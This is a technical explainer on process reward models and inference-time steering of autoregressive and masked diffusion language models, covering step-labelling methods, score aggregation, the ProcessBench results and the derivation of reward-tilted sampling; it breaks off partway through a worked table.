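# Process reward models at inference time: reward-tilted sampling compared with confidence-based decoding

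## What it means to steer a language model while it generates

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. A much simpler procedure, the decoder, uses those probabilities to choose the words of an answer. Steering a model at inference time means changing the decoder, or adding a score that guides it, while leaving the network's trained weights unchanged. The network being steered is called the base model.

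One way to steer a language model is to score its unfinished answers with a separate model, called a process reward model (PRM), and favour the continuations that score well. Confidence-based decoding uses no separate model and keeps whatever the base model predicts with the most confidence. Both approaches work in ordinary language models, which write from left to right, and in masked diffusion models, a newer kind that can fill in blanks in any order.

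### Writing from left to right

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the beginning of a text, a left-to-right (or autoregressive) model produces a probability for every token that could come next. The decoder picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer of L tokens is therefore a product:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

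A language model might be asked for the original price of a coat that costs £80 after a 20% discount. The answer is £100, since 80 is 80% of 100, but a common mistake is to add 20% of £80 and get £96. The model might begin its answer with "Add" with probability 0.6, "Divide" with probability 0.3 or "Let" (as in "Let x be the original price") with probability 0.1. A decoder that draws at random from these probabilities starts with "Add" six times in ten. The chosen word becomes part of the prefix, the partial generation on which every later token depends, and an ordinary decoder never goes back to change it.

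### Filling in blanks in any order

A masked diffusion model starts from a row of masked tokens. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, to predict tokens masked in ordinary text. For each text, they drew a masking rate between 0 and 1 and masked each token with that probability, so the training texts ranged from almost complete to almost entirely masked. LLaDA predicts each masked token using the words on both sides of it.

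To generate an answer, the decoder places masks after the prompt and the network predicts all of them at once. The decoder keeps some of the predictions, discards the rest by masking them again, and repeats. With eight masks and four equal rounds, it keeps two of the eight predictions in the first round, two of six new predictions in the second, and so on until no masks are left. In principle, the decoder should choose at random which predictions to discard. Nie and colleagues also tried discarding the least probable ones, and splitting the answer into blocks that the decoder completes from left to right.

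The network predicts each blank separately, so keeping several predictions in one round can produce words that don't fit together. If a sentence could equally well contain "Paris, France" or "Rome, Italy" and the decoder fills both blanks at once, half of the results put the city in the wrong country. Filling one blank per round avoids this, but the decoder must then choose which blank to fill next, a choice that doesn't arise in left-to-right writing. Even eight blanks can be filled in 40,320 different orders.

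If all of a network's predictions come from one consistent distribution over whole texts, sampling the blanks one at a time reproduces that distribution in any order, as Jeon, Jeon and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility*. Trained networks fall short of this ideal. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* that random order often lowers the quality of the text. Most systems instead choose the order by the network's confidence.

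Left-to-right models still dominate, though the gap at small sizes has narrowed. In *Dream 7B*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model, into a masked diffusion model that scored 81.0 on Sudoku puzzles, compared with 21.0 for Qwen2.5. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) introduced a successor to LLaDA that averages 63.9 on eight benchmarks, compared with 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B. After instruction training, it trails Qwen2.5 by 67.1 to 77.1, which they attribute largely to the reinforcement learning that only Qwen2.5 received. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled diffusion language models to 100 billion parameters.

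### Temperature, entropy and KL divergence

Temperature, written T, sets how strongly the decoder favours likely tokens. The decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, the decoder squares them before rescaling, so the coat problem's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2, they flatten to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. This limit is greedy choice, where the answer always begins with "Add".

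Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out a distribution is. For the original three probabilities it is 0.90. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of choices, here about 2.5; three equally likely words would give exactly 3. The effective number falls to 1.8 at T = 0.5 and to 1 under greedy choice. Fang and colleagues apply the same conversion to whole texts, as an average per token, to measure how much room a decoder leaves for different answers.

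KL divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), measures how far a steered distribution q has moved from the base model's distribution p. It is zero only when the two are identical. Sampling the first word at T = 0.5 instead of T = 1 gives a divergence of 0.09, and greedy choice gives 0.51. This matters for steering by reward because a decoder that maximizes only the score can produce text that the base model would hardly ever generate. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from an objective of reward minus a penalty for KL divergence. The solution is a reward-tilted distribution, which reweights the base model's probabilities toward answers that score well.

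### One attempt or many

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with a single sampled answer. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). On one of the paper's example problems, a single sample passed the tests with probability 0.17, so the chance that at least one of ten samples would pass was about 84%. On another, the probability was 0.005, and a hundred samples would have about a 39% chance of including a correct one.

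Researchers have to estimate these figures from a limited number of samples. Using the observed success rate in the simple formula gives a biased estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k among the n includes at least one correct answer. With one correct answer in four, this method gives a pass@2 of 0.5, while the simple formula gives 0.44.

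A change that raises pass@1 can lower pass@k. In one of the Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a hundred near-identical attempts are little better than one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal in training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems beat their base models at k = 1 but lost to them at large k, by about 9% at k = 128 in one test with a 32-billion-parameter model. Pass@k therefore serves as a measure of exploration, meaning how many problems a model can solve at all.

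The share of problems with at least one correct sample can overstate what a user gets, because a person or program still has to pick out the correct answer. With a further-trained version of Codex, a hundred samples included a working program for 77.5% of the problems. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, a form of confidence, gave a working program for 44.5%, compared with 37.7% when only one sample was generated.

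### Scores for finished and unfinished answers

An outcome reward R applies to a complete answer. For the coat problem, it could be 1 if the answer is £100 and 0 otherwise. A process score applies to a partial generation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines a process reward model as one that scores each step of the reasoning, given the problem and the steps before it.

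An unfinished answer is not yet right or wrong, so it is less obvious what its score should mean. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a PRM as an approximation to the value of a partial generation, which is the expected outcome reward if the base model continues from there without help. Suppose the model corrects its mistake and reaches £100 only 5% of the time after "Add", but reaches £100 90% of the time after "Divide" and 80% after "Let". The values of the three openings are then 0.05, 0.9 and 0.8. Their average, weighted by the probabilities of the opening words, is 0.38, which is the value of the empty answer and also the model's pass@1 on this problem.

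Other process scores measure only whether the steps so far are correct. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained one on labels from human annotators. The two kinds of score can differ, because "Let x be the original price" is a correct step even if the model then gets the algebra wrong.

### What is surest and what is likely to end well

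At each step, a decoder can rank its options by the base model's confidence in them or by their value, meaning how likely they are to lead to a right answer. On the coat problem, the first word with the highest confidence is "Add", which leads to the right answer 5% of the time, whereas the one with the highest value is "Divide", which leads to it 90% of the time. Plain sampling is right 38% of the time, better than choosing by confidence, but using a temperature of 0.5 for the first word alone lowers that to 23%. Over ten attempts, plain sampling finds the right answer at least once about 99% of the time, compared with about 40% for a decoder that always opens with "Add" and samples the rest.

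In a masked diffusion model, the conflict also affects which blank to fill first. Suppose the network gives "96" a probability of 0.7 in the blank for the final figure, more than it gives any word in the opening blank. A confidence-based decoder writes the result first, and the working then has to fit around it. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DPRM*, describe this kind of error as "a locally confident but globally poor choice". When they let an estimate of the final reward influence the order in which a model called PUMA filled in tokens, the decoder filled in numbers later, when more of the surrounding text was in place.

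Choosing the token with the highest probability at each step can even miss the most probable complete text under the base model. In a two-token example adapted from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), the model gives "ab" a probability of 0.4 and "ba" and "bb" 0.3 each. The most likely first token is b, with a probability of 0.6, but the most likely complete text is "ab". Lowering the temperature makes the model choose b more often, because it sharpens each step without accounting for how probability is divided among the continuations.

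The coat problem is designed to mislead, so it makes confidence look worse than it usually is. Bu and colleagues themselves call confidence a strong and efficient heuristic, and it needs no extra computation because the network has already computed the probabilities. A real decoder also doesn't have the true values 0.05 and 0.9, only a PRM's estimates of them. A PRM that mistook "Add 20%" for a sound step and scored it at 0.95 would lead to £96 as reliably as confidence does.

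### Why this matters for alignment

Developers usually make a model more helpful or less harmful by training it further. That is expensive, and Chittepu and colleagues point out that it may have to be repeated for each application, group of users or change in safety requirements. Steering at inference time changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Process scores can also catch wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A check on the final answer easily catches wrong results but misses this kind of error, which Uesato and colleagues describe as a safety concern.

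Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that systems that train or search with a reward model are "only as reliable as the reward model itself". A reward model's score can fail by leaving something out. Suppose one reply has a helpfulness of 3 and a harmfulness of 2, and another has 2 and 0. A decoder that scores only helpfulness picks the first reply, despite its harmfulness. If the decoder also subtracts harmfulness at full weight, it picks the second, by 2 to 1. The choice flips at a weight of one half. Chittepu and colleagues introduced a way to calibrate that weight to a stated limit on expected harm, whereas earlier methods left it to manual tuning.

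Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models still lose accuracy when the subject, question difficulty or reasoning format is unfamiliar. Even with an accurate score, methods that sample candidates and select among them depend on the base model producing good ones. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tries to ease this limit by using the reward model's gradients to insert a few guiding tokens into the text.

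## How process reward models score an unfinished answer

Most process reward models are language models that developers have trained further to read a problem and part of an answer and output a number, usually between 0 and 1, instead of more text. How useful the number is for steering depends on what the training labels measured, which differs considerably between models.

### From text to step scores

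Before scoring an answer, the system has to cut it into steps. In mathematics the usual cut is at line breaks, and Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their answer-writing model to put each step on a new line. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some models without that training broke their answers into fragments while others packed several pieces of reasoning into one paragraph, so they had another model divide the text again. Code has no obvious steps, and scoring every line can require hundreds of scores for one program. In *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prompt the base model to organise its program into functions, with the main one first, and count each function as a step.

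The system then inserts a marker token after each step. At each marker, the network produces probabilities for the next token as usual, and the score is the probability of one particular token. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), that token is "Yes", and its probability is divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so if "Yes" has 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Some developers instead replace the network's output layer with a small one that produces a single number.

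*Test-Time Scaling with Diffusion Language Models via Reward-Guided Stitching* (Miles, Toker and colleagues, 2026) scores all the steps of an answer in one run of the network. This works because a left-to-right network's output at a marker depends only on the text before it. For the same reason, a PRM can score the opening of an answer before the rest exists, which steering requires.

### Combining the scores

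To rank whole answers, the system has to combine the step scores into one number, and the ranking can depend on the rule it uses. Suppose a PRM scores two three-step answers to the coat problem. Answer A gets 0.95, 0.45 and 0.95, and answer B gets 0.75 for every step.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.45 | 0.75 | B |
| Product | 0.41 | 0.42 | B |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.75 | A |
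| Last step | 0.95 | 0.75 | A |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole answer is correct. Lightman and colleagues used the product for this reason. The product penalizes long answers. For example, ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60, slightly less than three steps at 0.85. In their tests, using the lowest step score instead made little difference. When they picked the best of 1,860 answers per problem, the chosen answer was correct for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

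Other developers average the step scores. Miles and colleagues use the geometric mean, which removes the penalty for length, and FunPRM uses the ordinary mean. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared rules for filtering training data and found that the mean worked better than the minimum or the sum. A single badly scored step can determine the minimum, and the sum favours long answers.

Multiplying the scores is wrong if each one is instead the chance that the final answer will be right. If the score stays at 0.5 for three steps, the answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, not 0.125, because the last score already takes the earlier steps into account. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports tests that confirm this. The last score worked best for PRMs trained to predict success, while the product and the minimum worked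 better for PRMs trained on judgements of each step.

### Labels from people

The first labels for individual steps came from human annotators. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a model's answer beside a reference solution and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 answers.

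Lightman and colleagues collected PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 step labels on 75,000 answers. For most of the dataset, annotators stopped labeling at the first bad step. To make each label more informative, the team mainly showed them answers that its current PRM had scored highly but that ended in a wrong result. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each of these answers. In a smaller simulated experiment, this selection method made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

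### Labels from rollouts

Because human labels are expensive, many later papers use rollouts instead. A language model, called the completer, finishes the answer several times from the end of a given step, and a program checks the results. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used eight rollouts per step and described two kinds of label. The soft label is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

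If three of eight rollouts succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The standard error of the soft label is

√(0.375 × 0.625 / 8) ≈ 0.17

so the completer's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.69. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 94 rollouts for this one step. A PRM that learns from hundreds of thousands of such labels can average out much of the random error.

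Hard labels have a bias that averaging does not remove and that extra rollouts can make worse. In the coat problem, an answer that opens with "Add" ends correctly 5% of the time. This bad opening gets a label of 1 if at least one of N rollouts succeeds, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95^N, or 19% for four rollouts, 34% for eight and 96% for 64. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and became less accurate as they added rollouts, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones.

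The opposite mistake happens on hard problems. If the completer succeeds only 10% of the time from a correct step, all eight rollouts will fail 43% of the time, and the step will get a hard label of 0. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) therefore varied the number of rollouts, from 32 per step on the easiest problems to 128 on the hardest.

That quickly takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes an earlier method that reduces the computation by using binary search to find the first mistake. If the completer can still succeed from the middle of the answer, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. In a wrong answer of sixteen steps, this takes about four tests instead of sixteen. The method relies on the completer succeeding before a mistake and failing after one, but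 the figures above show that this doesn't always happen.

Several teams have tried to clean up rollout labels with a second source of evidence:

- Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had a large language model judge every step and kept only the answers where it agreed with the rollouts about the location of the mistake. About 40% of the data survived. A PRM trained on this remainder found mistakes much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.
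- FunPRM uses unit tests, which show reliably whether a finished program works. It adjusts the labels of partial programs so that a PRM trained on them predicts the test results more accurately. When FunPRM chose among eight programs by OpenAI's o4-mini, the share of problems solved rose from 77.1% to 80.9%. A reward model that scored only complete programs reached 79.4%, which on a test of 131 problems is a difference of two.
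- *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) turns each step of a logic problem into a form that Z3, an automatic theorem prover, can check. This avoids rollouts but needs steps that translate into formal logic.

### Reasoning before scoring

A standard PRM scores each step in a single run of the network, however hard the step is to check. GenPRM, a generative PRM, first writes an analysis of the step and a short program that tests it. The system runs the program, adds the output to the text, and then takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. It can repeat this process and average the results. With averaging, a GenPRM with 7 billion parameters found mistakes more accurately than a standard PRM with 72 billion.

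The drawback of GenPRM is that it has to generate text for each step it scores. This matters little when checking one finished answer, but a decoder that compares many partial generations at every step has to repeat that work for each one.

GenPRM also labels steps differently. Zhao and colleagues divided the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate before it, and accepted the step if the ratio was at least 0.8. A step that lowers the rate from 0.60 to 0.45 has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, although it would almost certainly pass under ordinary hard labeling.

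### Three things a score can mean

These labels lead to three kinds of score. **Correctness** is the probability that the steps so far contain no mistake. **Value**, for right-or-wrong answers, is the probability that the base model will reach a right final answer if it continues from these steps. **Progress** is how much the latest step changed the value.

A step's correctness and its value can differ in either direction. Suppose a problem allows two correct first steps. The base model goes on to solve the problem 80% of the time after the first and 10% after the second, because the method that follows the second is too long for it. A perfect correctness score is 1 for both steps, so a decoder needs a value score to prefer the easier route. Conversely, a step may contain a slip that the base model usually corrects later. Its correctness is 0, but its value may be 0.7, and a decoder that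 discards it loses a promising answer. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) makes the similar point that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the right answer.

Steering requires a score for value, meaning how likely a partial answer is to end in a right one, because the decoder is choosing which partial answer to continue. A score for the correctness of the steps so far is the better guide for someone who also wants sound reasoning, such as a teacher, but it then serves a different goal rather than estimating the chance of a right answer.

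Setlur and colleagues argue that a step's score should also include progress, meaning how much the step changes the chance of success. In their example, one candidate step lowers that chance by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20. If the first goes from 0.60 to 0.55 and the second from 0.30 to 0.50, ranking by value puts the first step ahead, even though it made success less likely. They instead add a multiple of progress to value. With equal weights, the first step scores 0.50 and the second 0.70. Step-by-step search with a PRM trained for this purpose was over 8% more accurate than ranking complete answers with an outcome reward model.

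However, progress can't replace value. A step that raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.30 shows more progress than one that lowers it from 0.90 to 0.85, but the second answer is still much more likely to succeed. A decoder that compares different partial answers needs their current values, each of which is the value of the empty answer plus the sum of all changes since then.

Value also depends on which model finishes the answer. Rollout labels estimate the success rate of the completer, which may be stronger or weaker than the base model that the PRM later guides. Setlur and colleagues deliberately use a different model to measure progress, because a very strong model succeeds after almost any step and a very weak one after hardly any, so neither separates good steps from bad. In value estimates, however, this mismatch causes error. A PRM trained on labels from a strong completer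 will overrate partial answers that only a strong model can finish correctly.

The labels also don't fully determine what a PRM learns. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, and its scores agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with its own training labels. They warned that this might be specific to their grade-school problems. In contrast, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that four published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of answers, so their scores under the minimum rule largely reflected the result rather than the steps leading to it.

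### How accurate the scores are

Most published accuracy figures measure correctness. The best-known test, ProcessBench, contains 3,400 answers to math problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. A model has to find the earliest mistake in each answer or report that there is none. Experts with doctoral-level training labeled the answers, and Zheng and colleagues dropped the roughly 30% on which too few experts agreed.

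Some of the test's answers reached the correct result despite a mistake in the reasoning. For the grade-school problems in GSM8K, 3.5% of answers with the correct result contained a mistake, compared with 51.8% for the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH.

The ProcessBench score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: one on answers with a mistake and one on answers without. A PRM that approves everything gets 0% and 100%, and so an F1 of 0. In January 2025, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reported these averages over the four parts of the test:

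| Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B (rollout labels) | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K (human labels) | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to find mistakes | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (rollouts and a model judge in agreement) | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (same method) | 78.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted to find mistakes | 87.9 |

When PRMs were trained from the same network on different sources of labels, human labels gave an F1 of 56.5 on ProcessBench, a language model's judgements 46.5 and rollouts 40.1, even though the human dataset was less than a third the size of the others. The order reversed when each PRM had to pick the best of eight answers. The PRM trained on rollouts picked a correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the model's judgements and 64.9% for human labels. These gaps are small, and a majority vote among the eight answers did better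 than all three, at 66.2%. Still, we would expect a reversal if rollouts train a PRM to estimate value and human labels train it to judge correctness, since picking the right answer depends on value and ProcessBench measures correctness.

The same distinction may explain a disagreement about soft and hard labels. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that hard labels worked clearly better after they filtered the data. They argued that a step is either right or wrong, so a fraction only adds noise. That is a good argument if the goal is to judge correctness, but steering relies on the fraction itself. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains its PRM directly on the fractions.

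Work in 2026 has reduced the need for human labels but hasn't removed it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a PRM trained without step labels or known answers from annotators. The PRM beat a prompted language model by 8 to 14 F1 points, depending on the part of ProcessBench.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) improved on a conventionally supervised PRM by 9.2%, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was trained on far more step labels, had the best overall result in that comparison.

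Newer tests cover more kinds of mistakes and tasks. In PRMBench, a reward model has to find every faulty step, not just the first, and also detect redundant reasoning. On this test, *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports that its labels beat progress labels by 11% and rollout labels by 22%. VisualProcessBench has 26,950 human labels on reasoning about images. In Agent Error Bench, which *GPRM* (2026) uses, the reward model has to find the earliest critical mistake made by AI agents that shop online or do household tasks in a simulation.

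Tests such as ProcessBench usually turn each score into a yes or no with a threshold, often 0.5, so 0.55 and 0.95 count as the same verdict. A decoder that weights partial generations by their scores treats those two scores very differently, so a PRM can do well on ProcessBench and still give poor guidance.

### When a model trained on complete answers scores a beginning

Many steering methods score the unfinished text with an ordinary outcome reward model instead of a PRM. In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on pairs of chatbot replies in which people had preferred one to the other. They cut both replies to the same length and scored what remained. The preferred reply scored higher in 57% of pairs when cut to five tokens and 60% when cut to fifty, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

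Xie and colleagues set 100% as the ideal, because a decoder could then find the best reply by always taking the highest-scoring next token. No realistic score could reach 100%. Five tokens often contain nothing that separates a good reply from a bad one, and a promising opening sometimes leads to a poor reply by chance, so even the exact value would often rank the "wrong" beginning higher. The 57% therefore overstates the fault in the reward models, although the small improvement at fifty tokens suggests that more text alone doesn't solve the problem.

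The proposed remedy, SP-PRM, trains the reward model on the beginnings of replies. It cuts each pair of replies at random points and keeps the original preference as the label. Because this label is often arbitrary for short beginnings, a second reward model checks it. SP-PRM drops the pairs on which the label and the second model disagree, and gives more weight to those with a large difference in score. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a search that chose text chunk by chunk, GPT-4 judged 74% of replies to be at least as good as the unguided model's, up from 68% with the original reward model. Without the second model's check, the share was only 65%, so training on beginnings helped only when the labels were checked.

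### Why partly masked text is harder

A model that writes an eight-token answer from left to right passes through eight prefixes, while a masked diffusion model could encounter any of 256 patterns of filled and empty positions. Many of these patterns contain no complete step. The final figure may already be in place while half the working is missing, and there is no natural place for a marker. *RFG* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes step labels for such text as expensive and even impossible to collect.

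Nobody can say whether half a sentence is a valid deduction, but a developer can still estimate its value, meaning the chance that it leads to a correct answer. A masked diffusion model can fill in any pattern of gaps, so the developer can run rollouts from the unfinished answer and count how many succeed. The difficulties are that rollouts take a lot of compute and that the process reward model must be able to score text full of gaps.

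Miles and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only finished answers. A diffusion model writes several answers, an ordinary PRM scores their steps, and the best steps go to a left-to-right model that writes the final answer. The PRM therefore never guides the unmasking. Their system averaged 72.4 on six tests, compared with 48.5 for the diffusion model alone, though some of that gain must come from the additional model.

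### Step rewards from two diffusion models

RFG, short for reward-free guidance, does guide the unmasking, and it needs no PRM. It uses two versions of a diffusion model: a reference model p₀ and an enhanced model p₁, which has had further training, for example by reinforcement learning. If that training maximises a reward R with a penalty for moving away from p₀, its ideal result is the reward-tilted distribution, in which p₁(x) is proportional to p₀(x) exp(βR(x)). Solving for the reward gives

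R(x) = (1/β) ln [p₁(x) / p₀(x)] + constant

The two models together thus contain a reward, even if nobody has access to the original one. Both models build an answer by a series of unmasking moves, and the probability of the series is the product of the probabilities of the moves. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each move has its own reward:

r(move) = (1/β) ln [p₁(move) / p₀(move)]

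In the coat problem, suppose the reference model gives "Add", "Divide" and "Let" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the opening blank, and the enhanced model gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With β = 1, "Divide" and "Let" each have a score of ln 2, or 0.69, and "Add" has a score of ln ⅓, or −1.10.

The running total of these rewards measures the value of a partial generation, in the sense of expected exponentiated reward. This expectation is the average of exp(βr) over the endings the reference model could produce, where r is the total reward of all the moves. For each ending, exp(βr) is the ratio p₁/p₀ for the moves so far times the same ratio for the moves still to come. Averaging the second ratio over p₀ cancels p₀ and leaves the sum of p₁ over all possible endings, which is 1. The average therefore equals the ratio for the moves so far, and its logarithm divided by β is the running total.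 The reward for a single move measures progress because it is the change in that total.

At each move, RFG combines the two models' predictions:

ln p* = (1 + w) ln p₁ − w ln p₀ + constant

With w = 0, the combined probabilities are those of the enhanced model, and larger values amplify the changes from the further training. With w = 1, the probabilities of "Add", "Divide" and "Let" become 0.04, 0.72 and 0.24. The decoder still needs a rule for choosing which blank to fill, and it can apply a confidence-based rule to the combined probabilities.

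When w is above 0, the formula sharpens each move without accounting for how it will sharpen later ones. The resulting distribution over complete answers is generally not exactly reward-tilted, for the same reason that a low temperature at each token doesn't reliably favour the most probable complete text.

Chen, Xu and colleagues tested RFG with LLaDA and Dream on two mathematics and two programming benchmarks, and accuracy rose by up to 9.2 percentage points over the enhanced model alone. RFG also beat a plain average of the two models' predictions, which takes the same amount of compute. Accuracy also improved when the enhanced model had only instruction training, although the argument from reinforcement learning doesn't strictly apply there. RFG has to run two networks at every step, and it can steer only towards what the enhanced model has already learned to favour, so a new reward requires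 training a new model.

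## The case for reward-tilted sampling

A PRM supplies scores, but the decoder still needs a rule for using them. The simplest rule is to continue with whichever step scores highest. Advocates of reward-tilted sampling instead want the decoder to sample answers at random, as the base model does, but from a distribution that gives more weight to answers with a high reward. Golowich and colleagues treat steering as a sampling problem, so a method succeeds if its samples follow the intended distribution, whether or not they include the highest-scoring answer.

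The target stays close to the base model because a reward usually covers only part of what makes an answer good. For example, a check on the final figure of a calculation doesn't measure whether the working is readable or even in the right language. The base model's probabilities do reflect these qualities, because the model learned from a huge amount of text.

### From a penalised reward to a tilted distribution

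The derivation starts from an objective that *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) calls canonical for alignment at inference time. Let p be the base model's distribution over complete answers and q any other distribution. The objective is the average reward under q minus a penalty for moving away from p:

J(q) = E_q[R] − (1/β) KL(q‖p)

The objective subtracts 1/β for each unit of KL divergence, so a small β keeps q close to the base model, and raising β gives reward more weight.

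A short proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, gives the best q. It uses the reward-tilted distribution

p_β(x) = p(x) exp(βR(x)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(βR) over the base model's answers and makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for the reward gives R(x) = (1/β)[ln(p_β(x)/p(x)) + ln Z]. With that in place of R, the terms in p cancel and the objective becomes

J(q) = (1/β) [ln Z − KL(q‖p_β)]

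Only the last term, KL(q‖p_β)/β, depends on q. It is zero when q is the tilted distribution p_β and positive otherwise, so any other q falls short of the maximum by that amount. For this reason, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) treats maximising the penalised reward and sampling from the tilted distribution as the same problem. The exponential comes from penalising KL divergence, and a different penalty would give a different formula. *S³* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) arrives at the same form by setting a fixed limit on the KL divergence instead of penalising it.

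Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the tilted distribution as a posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(βR) as the evidence. They were writing about training, where developers use the same objective to fit a model to human preferences, but a decoder can aim for the same distribution without changing the weights. They also separate the choice of target from the method of reaching it, because each can go wrong independently. The reward may be a poor description of what people want, or the samples may not follow the target. For example, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* adds vectors to the network's internal state just before it predicts each token. This method can produce only a limited family of distributions, which generally doesn't include the tilted one.

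For right-or-wrong rewards, the tilt multiplies the weight of every right answer by e^β and leaves the weights of wrong answers unchanged. This raises the odds of success by a factor of e^β, or 2.7 at β = 1. A problem that the base model solves 1% of the time is solved 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 60% at β = 5, so a mild tilt does little for hard problems. The relative probabilities of the right answers stay the same. As β grows without limit, the probability of a wrong answer goes to zero, leaving the base model's distribution over right answers. Golowich and colleagues use R itself as the weight, which gives this limit directly for right-or-wrong rewards.

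### One step at a time

The tilted distribution covers complete answers, but a decoder has to choose the next step before it knows the ending. Let z be a partial generation, and let h(z) be the average of exp(βR) over all the ways in which the base model could finish it. This is its value in the sense of expected exponentiated reward. In a left-to-right model, adding up the tilted probabilities of all complete answers that begin with z gives

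p_β(z) = p(z) h(z) / Z

If z′ is the same text with one more step, the probability of that step is p_β(z′) divided by p_β(z). The Z cancels:

p_β(z′ | z) = p(z′ | z) × h(z′) / h(z)

The decoder multiplies the base probability of each step by the value after the step, h(z′), divided by the value before it, h(z). This is the Doob h-transform. A step that doubles the value becomes twice as likely. The new probabilities already sum to 1, because h(z) is the average of h(z′) over the base model's possible next steps. DPRM, the method of Bu and colleagues, uses the same ratio when choosing which blank to fill.

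For right-or-wrong rewards, h follows from the chance of success s:

h = 1 + s(e^β − 1)

A PRM that estimates the chance of success therefore provides everything the rule needs. With graded rewards, the average reward isn't enough. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 0.5 and another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, but at β = 2, h is 2.72 for the first and 4.19 for the second. The tilt favours the riskier opening by a factor of about 1.5. This preference strengthens as β grows, until in the limit only the best possible ending counts.

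### A choice between two steps

Suppose the base model takes step A with probability 0.7 and then succeeds 20% of the time, or step B with probability 0.3 and then succeeds 80% of the time. Out of 100 answers, 70 take step A and 14 of those succeed, while 30 take step B and 24 of those succeed, so the base model's success rate is 38%. A decoder that always takes the more probable step, A, succeeds only 20% of the time.

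At β = 1, h is 1.344 after A, 2.375 after B and 1.653 before the choice. The tilted probability of A is 0.7 × 1.344 / 1.653 = 0.569. Other tilt strengths work the same way:

| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Success, all steps tilted | Success, only this step tilted |
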